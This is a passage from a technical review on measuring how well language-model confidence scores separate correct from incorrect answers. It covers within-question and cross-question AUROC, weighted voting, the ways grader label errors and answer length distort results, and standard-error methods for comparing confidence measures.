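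Yeats and colleagues put the tasks on a common scale by changing each numerical answer by small amounts, such as 1 or 5, and recalculating the score. They then expressed the original score as a number of standard deviations from the average score of the altered versions. For the smallest errors, this raised the pooled AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96. The method requires answers that can be suitably altered, which is easy for numbers but harder for free text.

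### Measures within and across questions

Three measures keep the two kinds of separation apart:

- **Within-question AUROC**, as Zhou and colleagues define it, is the ordinary AUROC calculated separately for each question and then averaged, with every question counting equally. It leaves out questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.
- **The cross-question concordance index**, or C-index, compares questions instead of answers. Zhou and colleagues calculate each question's average score and the share of its answers that are correct. The index is the probability that, of two questions with different accuracy, the one with higher accuracy also has the higher average score. It gives half credit for tied scores. It includes questions that the model always gets right or wrong, but leaves out pairs of questions with equal accuracy.
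- **Within-question discrimination**, or WQD, comes from *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. It is the share of all same-question pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score. It also leaves out questions with only correct or only incorrect answers.

Within-question AUROC weights questions equally, while WQD gives more weight to questions with more pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Suppose a model answers two questions 30 times each. It gets 15 answers right on the first, which makes 225 pairs, and one right on the second, which makes 29. If AUROC is 0.6 on the first question and 0.9 on the second, within-question AUROC is 0.75. With no ties, WQD is 0.63, because the first question has most of the pairs.

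The printed formula for WQD gives no credit for ties, but the paper's results suggest that its calculation may have treated them differently. The paper reports a WQD of 52.2% for a confidence measure with only two values. Without credit for ties, such a measure would need a within-question AUROC of at least about 0.72 to reach that score, assuming it worked equally well on every question. That seems too high for the least useful of the study's four measures.

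Online advertisers have used a similar measure for years. *Optimized Cost per Click in Taobao Display Advertising* (2017) reports that a higher AUROC for click predictions did not always lead to better results in production. It therefore calculates AUROC separately for each combination of user and ad position, leaves out groups with only clicks or only non-clicks, and averages the rest, weighting each group by its number of views or clicks.

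Leaving out questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong complicates comparisons between models, because the remaining questions differ from model to model. A fair comparison should use only the questions on which each model gave at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

### Questions are easier to separate than answers

Zhou and colleagues tested five reasoning models on two years of AIME competition problems and on GPQA-Diamond. They compared four certainty scores, each averaged over all the tokens in a response. The logit gap is the log-probability of the most probable token minus that of the 20th most probable. Self-certainty is the average negative log-probability of the 20 most probable tokens, which is high when most of those tokens are very unlikely. The other two scores are negative entropy and the log-probability of the most probable token.

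| Certainty score | Within-question AUROC | Cross-question C-index |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.740 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Maximum log-probability | 0.528 | 0.659 |

The C-index was higher in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score, although the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only 34 of them. Results varied widely between models. With the logit gap as the score, within-question AUROC was 0.674 for Qwen3-8B but 0.529 for GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than chance.

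The two columns measure different things, so their definitions could explain part of the gap between them. The C-index uses scores averaged over many responses, which are less noisy than single-response scores. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared individual correct and incorrect responses. With the logit gap, the correct response scored higher in 58% of same-question pairs and 80% of different-question pairs, counting ties as half. Different-question pairs made up 99% of the total, so the pooled AUROC was 0.799, almost the same as for different-question pairs alone.

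Some of the C-index's advantage over within-question AUROC comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, which within-question AUROC cannot include. When Zhou and colleagues removed these questions, the C-index for the logit gap fell from 0.740 to 0.666. It was still 0.05 higher than within-question AUROC, but the confidence interval for this difference just included zero. For negative entropy and maximum log-probability, the difference stayed clearly above zero. Removing these questions gives a fairer test of which kind of separation is stronger, but the full set is more useful to a developer who wants to identify questions the model always gets wrong.

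The two kinds of information also appear in different parts of a response. The first 1,000 tokens were enough to rank questions by difficulty about as well as longer stretches did, but short openings contained almost no information about which response to a question was correct. That information was stronger near the end.

### Calibration can favor the wrong measure

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* tests whether confidence scores can make majority voting more efficient. The researchers sampled 30 responses per question from nine models on four datasets, and weighted each response's vote by its confidence. The table shows how many fewer responses a weighted vote needed to match the accuracy of plain voting, when the weighted vote used ten:

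| Confidence measure | Calibration error | WQD | Responses saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to the token "1" when asked to rate its response as 0 or 1. The best-calibrated measure was the least useful for voting, but the four measures ranked in the same order by WQD as by savings.

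This is good evidence against choosing voting weights by calibration. It is weaker evidence that separation must be measured within questions, because the comparison omits pooled AUROC, which might have ranked the four measures in the same order.

### Matching the metric to the use

A system that withholds answers or passes questions to a larger model has to compare different questions, so it needs separation across questions. If it decides after generating one answer, the ordinary AUROC with one answer per question is suitable, as are the abstention curves described earlier. If it decides how much effort to put into each question, the C-index is closer to the task. Voting and best-of-n selection (generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score) choose among answers to the same question, so they need separation within questions.

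Zhou and colleagues combined both uses in one system. The system used certainty in the first 1,000 tokens to decide how many responses to sample, and certainty in the last 500 to weight their votes. Compared with plain voting over 256 responses, it generated 82% fewer tokens and raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5%. The early scores accounted for the entire reduction in tokens, and the gain in accuracy came from the late scores.

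A correlation computed across all prompts can overstate how well scores separate responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference ratings across all responses, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Choosing the highest-scoring response to each prompt achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved.

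Ties were a major cause, because GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both responses the same score in two thirds of same-prompt pairs. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to directly compare the two responses raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. GPT-5 could therefore tell the responses apart better than its separate scores indicated.

### Why better ranking may not change a vote

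Even perfect separation within a question may not change the result of a vote. In the earlier example from Zhou and colleagues, one correct response scores 2 and four identical wrong ones score 1 each, so the wrong answer wins the weighted vote 4 to 2. Best-of-n selection would choose the correct response. Weighted voting would too if the four wrong answers were all different, because each would total only 1.

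The result of the vote also depends on the scale of the weights. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* converts each score s to exp(s/T) before adding up the votes, where T is a constant chosen on separate data. With T below 0.72, the correct response would have more than four times the weight of each wrong one and would win. Within-question AUROC is 1 in all of these cases because it does not depend on the scale of the scores or on whether wrong answers match.

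Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers to the same problem are identical. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, which allowed a comparison of the two modes within the same model. On all five benchmarks, reasoning made two wrong answers more likely to be identical. For the smaller model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51.

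Althoubi then compared seven kinds of confidence-weighted voting with plain majority voting. The test covered eight models, counting the two modes separately, and five benchmarks, with eight responses per problem. After correction for the number of tests, weighted voting was not significantly better than plain voting in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. Before correction, five were significant, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance.

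The study shows convincingly that these weights rarely change a vote among eight responses, but not that the scores contain no information about which response is correct. Weighted and plain voting agreed in 98.5% of 65,576 comparisons, which leaves about 1,010 disagreements, or fewer than four per combination on average. With four disagreements, an exact paired test could not reach the 5% level even if the weighted vote were right every time, so most of the 280 tests had little chance of finding an improvement. Across all the tests, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of disagreements, which implies an average gain of about 0.2 percentage points.

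Other studies have found larger but still small gains. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, weighting ten responses by P(True) raised accuracy by 1.1% compared with plain voting. In Zhou and colleagues' system, late certainty added 1.1 percentage points on average and helped four of the five models.

Althoubi notes that the 280 combinations do not cover methods that select or filter responses. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) uses a trained verifier to select one of 32 responses. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the error rate was 3.1% with the verifier and 24.7% with majority voting, counting only problems with at least one correct and one incorrect response. On grade-school mathematics, the difference was within noise. Because the verifier is a separately trained model, this result shows what a strong within-question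 score can achieve but does not show that a model's own confidence can do the same.

Althoubi concludes in the abstract that researchers should evaluate confidence signals on decisions instead of discrimination. That is the right test for choosing a system, because users see only the final answer. But the outcome of a vote also depends on the number of responses, how often wrong answers match and how the system sets the weights. A vote may fail to improve because the score is uninformative or because the voting rule uses it poorly, and within-question AUROC can help distinguish these causes. Althoubi's closing recommendation is more moderate, which is to evaluate signals on a decision and "not only on AUROC".

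### Pooled, averaged and separate results

A study with several groups of answers can report one AUROC for all the answers together, an average of the groups' AUROCs, or each group's value. These can differ greatly:

| Groups | Pooled | Equally weighted average | Separate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two questions with constant scores | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Datasets A and B, accuracy 10% and 90% | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
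| Three tasks in the study by Yeats and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.92, 0.69, 0.53 |

The pooled value suits a system that will apply one threshold to all the groups, provided it receives them in the same proportions as the test. An average across groups is better if each group gets its own threshold, but it can hide a group where the score separates correct from incorrect answers poorly. In the last row, the average is 0.71, although the score barely beats chance on one of the three tasks.

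The average also depends on the weights. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, studied predictions of death after brain injury at 35 European treatment centers. They used the c-index, a version of AUROC that also works for survival times. The average across centers was 0.75 when every center had equal weight and 0.84 when more precise estimates had more weight, because a few centers then dominated the average. The pooled value was 0.80.

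They recommend a random-effects analysis, which allows the true value to differ between centers. It gave an average of 0.77 and a range of 0.60 to 0.95 within which the value at a new center would probably lie. A range like this is more informative than an average for a developer who plans to use a confidence measure on a new dataset. But with only three or four datasets, the range would be very uncertain, so it is better to list the separate values.

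Separate AUROC values are not always directly comparable either, because correct guesses limit how high AUROC can go on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi supposes that a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, so that no score can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. If a is accuracy and K is the share of questions whose answers the model knows, the highest possible AUROC is ½(1 + K/a). Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of four-option GPQA-Diamond questions right, which implies that it knew 18% of the answers and could reach an AUROC of at most 0.735. Its agreement score had an AUROC of 0.605, only 0.13 below that limit. The limit is approximate, because a model that can rule out some options is not guessing completely at random.

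A study that has to pool answers from many questions can at least check which questions the top-ranked answers come from. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (*Filtered Reasoning Score*, 2026) sampled 16 responses per problem and kept the most confident 10% of all responses in each benchmark. More than 64% of problems contributed at least one response, and 22% of the selected responses came from problems that the model solved at most four times out of 16. The selection therefore included hard problems, but this check does not show whether correct responses were favored over incorrect ones to the same problem.

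## Errors in the correctness labels

Every metric described so far splits answers into correct and incorrect, so a grader's mistakes affect all of them. Marking one correct answer as incorrect changes AUROC, the mean gap, Cohen's d, and the error rate at every coverage level that includes that answer.

Few researchers check their automatic graders against human judgments. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. Of the 61 that used an automatic grader, only 14 made this comparison. The most common graders were language models acting as judges (26 papers) and formulas that measure word overlap with a reference answer (19 papers).

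ROUGE-L is a popular formula for scoring the overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer. The usual version is 2L/(m + n), where m and n are the numbers of words in the answer and the reference, and L is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. An answer counts as correct if it scores above a threshold the analyst picks. *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (Chattopadhyay, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.1. At that threshold, one shared word is enough if the answer and the reference together have fewer than 20 words. If the reference is "the Black Sea", the wrong answer "It flows into the Caspian" scores 0.25 and passes because both contain "the".

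A stricter threshold instead marks some correct answers as incorrect. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29, so it fails at the common thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5. Ilia and Aziz found that a threshold of 0.1 matched human labels better than 0.3 did on one Llama model's answers to trivia questions.

Faults in code can also produce wrong labels. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, examined widely used code for two other overlap formulas, ROUGE-2 and BLEU. The ROUGE-2 code returns zero whenever the answer or the reference has fewer than two words, and the BLEU code does so when either has fewer than four. Most reference answers in the datasets they studied have only one or two words, so the code marks many answers as incorrect regardless of their content.

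### Measured AUROC as a mixture

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show how label errors change AUROC. Let A be the true AUROC, p the share of answers marked right that are truly correct, and q the share of answers marked wrong that are truly incorrect. Drawing one answer from each marked group gives four kinds of pair:

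| Answer marked right | Answer marked wrong | Share of pairs | Chance that the answer marked right scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | pq | A |
| Correct | Correct | p(1 − q) | ½ |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | (1 − p)q | ½ |
| Incorrect | Correct | (1 − p)(1 − q) | 1 − A |

The last column assumes that the grader's mistakes are independent of the confidence score, both among correct answers and among incorrect ones. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the results gives the measured AUROC, which simplifies to

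measured AUROC = ½ + (p + q − 1)(A − ½).

If any labels are wrong, p + q − 1 is below 1, so the measured AUROC is closer to 0.5 than the true AUROC. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) uses the same linear relation to train classifiers on mislabelled data.

### Errors unrelated to the score

Suppose a grader marks the ten example answers and makes two random mistakes, rejecting one of the six correct answers and accepting one of the four incorrect ones. Then p is 5/6, q is 3/4, and p + q − 1 is 0.58. The true AUROC is 0.75, but the measured value averages 0.5 + 0.58 × 0.25 = 0.65.

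If several confidence measures score the same answers, p and q are the same for all of them, so errors of this kind shrink every AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the same factor. The measures' ranking stays the same on average, as long as p + q is above 1.

Comparisons between models are less safe, because p and q depend on accuracy. Suppose a grader gets a random 10% of labels wrong, and two models both have a true AUROC of 0.85. The first model is right half the time, and its measured AUROC will be 0.78. The second is right 90% of the time, so half of its answers marked wrong will actually be correct, and its measured AUROC will be 0.67. A third model with 50% accuracy and a true AUROC of 0.75 would have a measured AUROC of 0.70, so it would appear better than the second model even though it is worse. Ielanskyi and colleagues give a formula for measured AUROC under random errors, A(1 − 2e)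 + e, where A is the true AUROC and e is the share of mislabeled answers, but it assumes equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

When a model is very accurate, most of its apparent errors may be errors in the labels. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares GPT-6 with a system called JEV at judging 240 items from HaluEval, a dataset for detecting hallucinations. According to the dataset's labels, GPT-6 made 32 mistakes. After people corrected 28 labels, only four mistakes remained. If those label errors had been independent of GPT-6's confidence, a true AUROC of 0.85 would have been measured as 0.54. The corrections also reversed which system had the better Brier score and calibration.

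An analyst who knows p and q can solve the formula for the true AUROC, but each model needs its own values. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied similar corrections to estimates of model performance and found that using one set of judge error rates for two models could make the worse model look better, with high apparent confidence.

### Errors that depend on the score

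If the grader's mistakes are related to the confidence score, the measured AUROC can move in either direction. In each row below except the first, a grader rejects one correct answer and accepts one incorrect answer from the ten-answer example:

| Grader's mistakes | AUROC | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| One random answer from each group (average) | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Rejects the least confident correct answer, accepts the most confident incorrect one | 0.96 | 0.30 |
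| Rejects the most confident correct answer, accepts the least confident incorrect one | 0.38 | −0.07 |

The two mistakes cancel out, so the measured accuracy is 60% in every row. Comparing the measured accuracy with the true accuracy would therefore not reveal the problem.

These errors can also change which confidence measure ranks highest. Suppose a second measure has a true AUROC of 0.85 on the same answers, and its scores are unrelated to the grader's mistakes. Its measured AUROC would average 0.70. The first measure has a true AUROC of 0.75, but it would appear better than the second, at 0.96, if the grader rejected its least confident correct answer and accepted its most confident incorrect one.

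Two wrong labels out of ten is a high error rate, but lower rates can also distort AUROC. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) calculates that random errors move AUROC less when its true value is close to 0.5, but that the worst-case errors distort it severely whatever the true value. For example, with 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, ten random label errors leave a useless score at about 0.50. If the grader instead marks the five least confident correct answers as incorrect and the five most confident incorrect answers as correct, AUROC rises to about 0.59.

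### Answer length

To look for errors in correctness labels in practice, Santilli and colleagues tested seven graders and eight confidence measures on four question-answering datasets, using four models with about 7 billion parameters each. Changing only the grader changed the AUROC values and the ranking of the confidence measures.

Four people rated each of 450 answers to test which automatic graders could be trusted. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, which received the question, the reference and the answer, was one of the two graders that agreed best with these ratings. The other was AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. Graders based on word overlap or text similarity were very sensitive to the threshold for counting an answer as correct, and the best threshold varied between datasets.

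Santilli and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to answer length. The probability of a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer, and so does its ROUGE-L score if the extra words don't match the reference. A long correct answer therefore tends to get both low confidence and a "wrong" label, which improves the confidence measure's score even though the answer is correct. To test this, they used length alone as a confidence measure. It was competitive when overlap and similarity graders supplied the labels, but ranked last with the two language-model graders.

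*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found large effects of the same kind. It labelled a Mistral model's answers to real Google queries in two ways, with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

| Confidence measure | AUROC, ROUGE-L labels | AUROC, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

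Semantic entropy moved from fourth to first. Effective rank and EigenScore, which both use the model's internal states, had correlations of 0.80 and 0.89 with answer length for this model. However, ROUGE-L labels do not always inflate AUROC. For a Llama model on trivia questions, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.733 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.789 with the judge's labels.

Wrong answers may really be longer, so a correlation between length and the correctness labels doesn't prove that the grader is biased. In the same study, when the prompt included example answers, the average length of ten sampled Mistral responses had an AUROC of 0.713 with the judge's labels, higher than EigenScore's 0.694 and close to semantic entropy's 0.732. Length distorts a comparison only if the grader's mistakes also depend on it. Reporting the AUROC of length alone, with labels from a grader that people have checked,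 would show how much a more complex measure adds.

Length is only one possible cause. Santilli and colleagues suggest that unusual words could both lower a model's confidence and reduce its answer's overlap with the reference. They recommend language models as graders, but warn that using the same model to grade answers and supply confidence scores could make the grader's mistakes correlate with the scores. Similarly, if the same grader labels the training and test answers for a classifier that predicts correctness, the classifier can raise its AUROC by learning to predict the grader's mistakes.

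Ilia and Aziz measured how far graders can distort a ranking. They collected human labels for four models' answers to 300 questions, divided into three sets of 100, and ranked seven confidence measures by AUROC. They then repeated the ranking with automatic graders. They called a grader good if its F1 score against the human labels was above 0.7 (F1 combines precision and recall), and bad if it was below 0.3. Averaging their results over the 12 combinations of model and question set gives:

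| Labels | Average rank of the best measure | Average rank of the worst measure |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 7 |
| Good graders | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| Bad graders | 4.4 | 4.1 |

With bad graders, the best measure ranked slightly below the worst. Ilia and Aziz conclude that label errors misrepresent the most informative measures most. Part of that pattern is unavoidable because the top measure can only fall, and the human ranking is uncertain with 100 questions per set. But the results are strong evidence against trusting a ranking from a poor grader. Even F1 was only a rough guide to how well a grader would rank the measures, so Ilia and Aziz recommend testing the ranking directly against human labels.

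### Averaging over several graders

The choice of grader can also make a particular method look better than it is. Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the grader most favorable to each confidence measure. The lowest token log-probability in an answer ranked among the top three measures in 12.5% of tests with a reference set of graders, and in 50% with the most favorable grader. For perplexity, the share rose from 12.5% to 44%.

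One proposal is to use several language-model judges with different models and prompts, calculate AUROC from each judge's labels, and average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of AUROC was as high as 0.04, so a 95% interval would extend about 0.08 in each direction. Averaging over four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

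The halved standard deviation does not show that the average of four judges' results is close to the true AUROC. The estimate comes from repeated draws from 14 judge results per test, and the average of four independent draws always has half the standard deviation of a single draw, even if the judges are poor. Averaging does make a result depend less on the choice of judge, which prevents cherry-picking.

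Averaging the judges' AUROCs also does not correct the bias toward 0.5, because each AUROC is already biased. Combining the judges' labels before computing the AUROC can work better. Suppose three judges each get a random 10% of labels wrong, independently of one another, for a model with 50% accuracy and a true AUROC of 0.85. The average of their AUROCs would be 0.78. A majority vote would get only 2.8% of labels wrong, for an AUROC of 0.83. Real judges share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

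Neither method can correct a mistake that every judge makes, such as trusting a faulty reference answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA on which their judges disagreed most, and found obvious problems with most of them. One question asks what kodkods, margays and caracals are types of, and the reference answer is "(Wild) at", apparently missing a "c". Another asks who became Canada's prime minister "in November last year". Checking where judges disagree is therefore a useful way to find questions that need fixing or removing. Ielanskyi and colleagues also recommend tasks that a program can check exactly, such as coding problems.

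### A relabelled comparison

Cacioli's comparison of four models on trivia questions shows how much a grader can change published conclusions. The original grader accepted an answer if it exactly matched a known correct answer or closely resembled one as a string. It often rejected answers that gave the right name inside a longer sentence. Measured against 1,200 human judgments, it missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The rates differed because some models wrote much longer answers than others.

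Cacioli added a rule that accepts an answer if it contains a known correct answer as an unbroken run of words. Agreement with the human labels rose from 0.76 to 0.86, and the new rule wrongly accepted few answers (1.4%). The table shows results before and after the correction. In it, "information" means the share of uncertainty about correctness that the confidence scores remove.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Information |
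|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 42.8% → 47.8% | 0.839 → 0.847 | 0.292 → 0.300 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% → 56.0% | 0.855 → 0.792 | 0.328 → 0.206 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% → 58.4% | 0.831 → 0.833 | 0.276 → 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% → 62.7% | 0.747 → 0.760 | 0.143 → 0.151 |

After the correction, Mistral fell from first to third by both AUROC and information. Independent label errors would have lowered its original AUROC, but these errors raised it, so the correct answers that the grader marked wrong must have tended to have low confidence scores. This happened even though Cacioli averaged log-probabilities over tokens, which is meant to reduce the effect of length. The other three models' AUROCs rose slightly, as they would if their label errors were mostly unrelated to confidence.

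An earlier version of the paper reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence scores, with a rank correlation of −1.00. After the correction, the correlation was −0.80 on the trivia questions and 0.00 on a second dataset, and Cacioli withdrew the claim. Four models were too few to support it in any case, because a perfect inverse order would occur by chance one time in 24.

Several other findings held after the labels were corrected. The models' z-ROC slopes kept the same order on the trivia questions, and that order appeared again in the second dataset. Confidence was still least informative on science and technology questions for all four models. Raising the temperature lowered accuracy but barely changed how informative confidence was for three of the four. The rank correlation between information and the accuracy gained by withholding half the answers rose from 0.80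 to 1.00.

The new labels still contain errors. In a check of 630 answers from seven models, 18.4% of the answers that the corrected grader rejected were right, and this rate was 2.4 times as high for some models as for others. Cacioli therefore describes the corrected values as better than the old ones but not final, and advises caution about small differences between models. If the rate were 10% for one model and 24% for another, and these were the only label errors and were unrelated to confidence, a true AUROC of 0.85 would be measured as 0.815 for the first model and 0.766 for the second. This difference of about 0.05 is more than three times Llama-3-8B-Base's lead over Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

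## Sampling error and a procedure for fair comparison

Even with perfect labels, an AUROC from one set of questions is an estimate, and another set of similar questions would give a different value. The standard error measures how much these estimates typically vary. It depends mainly on the number of correct or incorrect answers, whichever is smaller, which for an accurate model is the number of incorrect answers.

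The number of pairs is a poor guide to precision because the pairs share answers. A test with 26 correct answers and four wrong ones has 104 pairs, but each wrong answer appears in 26 of them. If one wrong answer has an unusually high score, it alone can put up to a quarter of all pairs in the wrong order.

### The Hanley–McNeil formula

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula that allows for this overlap. If A is the AUROC, n₁ the number of correct answers and n₀ the number of wrong ones, then

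SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)]/(n₁n₀)}.

Q₁ is the probability that two random correct answers both outrank the same random wrong one. Q₂ is the probability that one random correct answer outranks two random wrong ones. An analyst can estimate both from the scores. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) gives a version that allows for ties. A common shortcut, which is exact for exponentially distributed scores, needs only A:

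Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

At an AUROC of 0.75, Q₁ is 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and A² is 0.5625. With 26 correct answers and four wrong ones,

SE = √[(0.1875 + 25 × 0.0375 + 3 × 0.0804)/104] = 0.11,

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.97. With 870 correct answers and 130 wrong ones, the standard error is 0.020 and the interval is 0.71 to 0.79.

The shortcut gives a different result if errors are the positive class, although AUROC itself stays the same. Normal scores with equal spread give values in between:

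| Correct answers | Wrong answers | SE, correct answers positive | SE, normal scores | SE, errors positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 870 | 130 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.026 |

As with Cohen's d, adding correct answers does little to reduce the standard error. With four wrong answers and an unlimited number of correct ones, the shortcut still gives a standard error of about 0.10.

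Better models therefore need larger test sets. Collecting 130 errors takes about 1,000 questions at 87% accuracy but 13,000 at 99%. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) calculates that if the true AUROC is 0.9 and the two groups have equal size and spread, a study needs 412 cases for an 80% chance that its confidence interval lies above 0.85. If the scores are normally distributed, matching that precision would take about 1,100 questions at 90% accuracy and 10,400 at 99%.

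Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, use a simpler rule: the standard error is at most about 1/(2√N), where N is the size of the rarer class. They compared 12 algorithms that make predictions from hospital records. For randomly generated tasks, they required at least 150 cases in the rarer class, which limits the standard error to 0.041. For clinical tasks, they required at least 40, which limits it to 0.079. The rule covers the worst case, so it is useful for planning but usually overstates the error. For 130 wrong answers it gives 0.044, about twice the values in the table.

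The normal approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, also works less well when the AUROC is near 1. In a simulation with 1% positive cases and an AUROC of 0.95, *Resolving power* found a 95% interval of 0.929 to 0.967, while the normal approximation gave 0.92 to 0.98.

### Two measures on the same answers

Comparing two confidence measures on the same answers is more precise than these standard errors suggest. If the test happens to include an unusually deceptive wrong answer, it will probably lower both AUROCs, and much of the effect will cancel in the difference. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) uses this correlation to reduce the standard error. If r is the correlation between the two estimates,

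SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂).

Suppose two AUROCs each have a standard error of 0.020. If they were measured on separate sets of answers, the standard error of their difference would be 0.028. If they were measured on the same answers and the two estimates had a correlation of r = 0.8, it would be 0.013. A difference of 0.03 would be about one standard error in the first case and more than two in the second.

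The usual test for such a difference comes from DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. It requires no assumption about the shape of the score distributions. For each correct answer, the analyst calculates the share of wrong answers that it outranks, counting ties as half. For each wrong answer, the analyst calculates the share of correct answers that outrank it. In the ten-answer example, these shares are:

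- **Correct answers:** 1, 0.875, 0.875, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5
- **Wrong answers:** 0.33, 0.67, 1 and 1

Both lists average 0.75, the AUROC. Their variances are 0.044 and 0.102, so

SE = √(0.044/6 + 0.102/4) = 0.18.

The four wrong answers contribute 78% of the squared standard error. The normal approximation is unsuitable for ten answers because its 95% interval would be 0.40 to 1.10, which extends past the maximum AUROC of 1.

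To compare two measures, the analyst repeats the calculation for the second and finds how the two sets of shares vary together. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains that this produces a 2×2 matrix of variances and covariances, which gives the standard error of the difference. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a z-score, and the difference is significant at the 5% level if the z-score is beyond ±1.96.

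The paired bootstrap is an alternative that also works for other metrics, such as the error rate at a given coverage. *pROC*, a software package for ROC analysis, draws cases at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, calculates both AUROCs on it, and records their difference. By default, it does this 2,000 times and uses the standard deviation of the differences as the standard error. Many researchers instead use the middle 95% of the differences as the 95% confidence interval.

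The package normally keeps the numbers of positive and negative cases fixed in each resample. Otherwise, about 1.4% of resamples from 26 correct and four wrong answers would contain no wrong answers, leaving AUROC undefined.

Resampling cannot make up for having very few errors. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six hallucination detectors on four small models. On one set of questions, agreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.932, with a bootstrap interval of 0.883 to 0.976, but only five of the 200 answers were hallucinations. A sixth hallucination with a score in the middle of the correct answers' scores would have lowered the AUROC to 0.86, which is below the interval. Cherif advises caution about this result.

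DeLong's test requires the same correctness labels for both scores, so it does not work for two models that get different questions wrong. A bootstrap works if it resamples questions and keeps both models' answers to each question together. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* needed this kind of comparison because fine-tuning a model to state better confidence also lowered its accuracy. The planned version of the training changed AUROC by −0.052 (paired interval −0.077 to −0.027). For a later version, the paper reports a gain of 0.168 (0.132 to 0.203), but the two printed AUROCs, 0.554 and 0.774, differ by 0.220. Either one of these figures is wrong or they come from different sets of answers.

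### Several answers to one question

*On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* notes that DeLong's method assumes that the models are fixed and the test cases are drawn independently. Ten answers to the same question are not independent, because a hard question tends to produce several wrong answers with similar scores.

In the extreme case, a model asked each question ten times gives the same answer with the same score every time. A test with 100 such questions has 1,000 answers but no more information than 100. Resampling the answers individually would make the standard error too small by a factor of about √10, or 3.2. Real answers vary more than this, so the understatement is usually smaller. Resampling whole questions, each with all its answers, corrects the problem.

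Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, generated ten responses per question to test TRACED, a method that scores reasoning by the path of the model's internal states. They kept all the responses to a question on the same side of the train-test split, which prevents leakage. They describe using 1,000 stratified resamples for the confidence intervals but do not mention keeping each question's responses together. If they resampled individual responses, the intervals are probably too narrow.

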